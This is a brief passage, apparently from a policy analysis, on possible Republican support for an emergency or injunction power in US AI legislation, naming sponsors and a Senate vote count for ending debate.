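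The emergency power has more potential Republican support than its rating suggests. Obernolte included one in the FRONTIER Act, as did Maloy in the SAFE AI outline. In the Senate, John Thune and Ted Cruz were reportedly considering an injunction power before their bill with Klobuchar stalled. If Thune and Cruz still wanted such a bill and Hawley joined them, Democrats would need only one more Republican to end debate.
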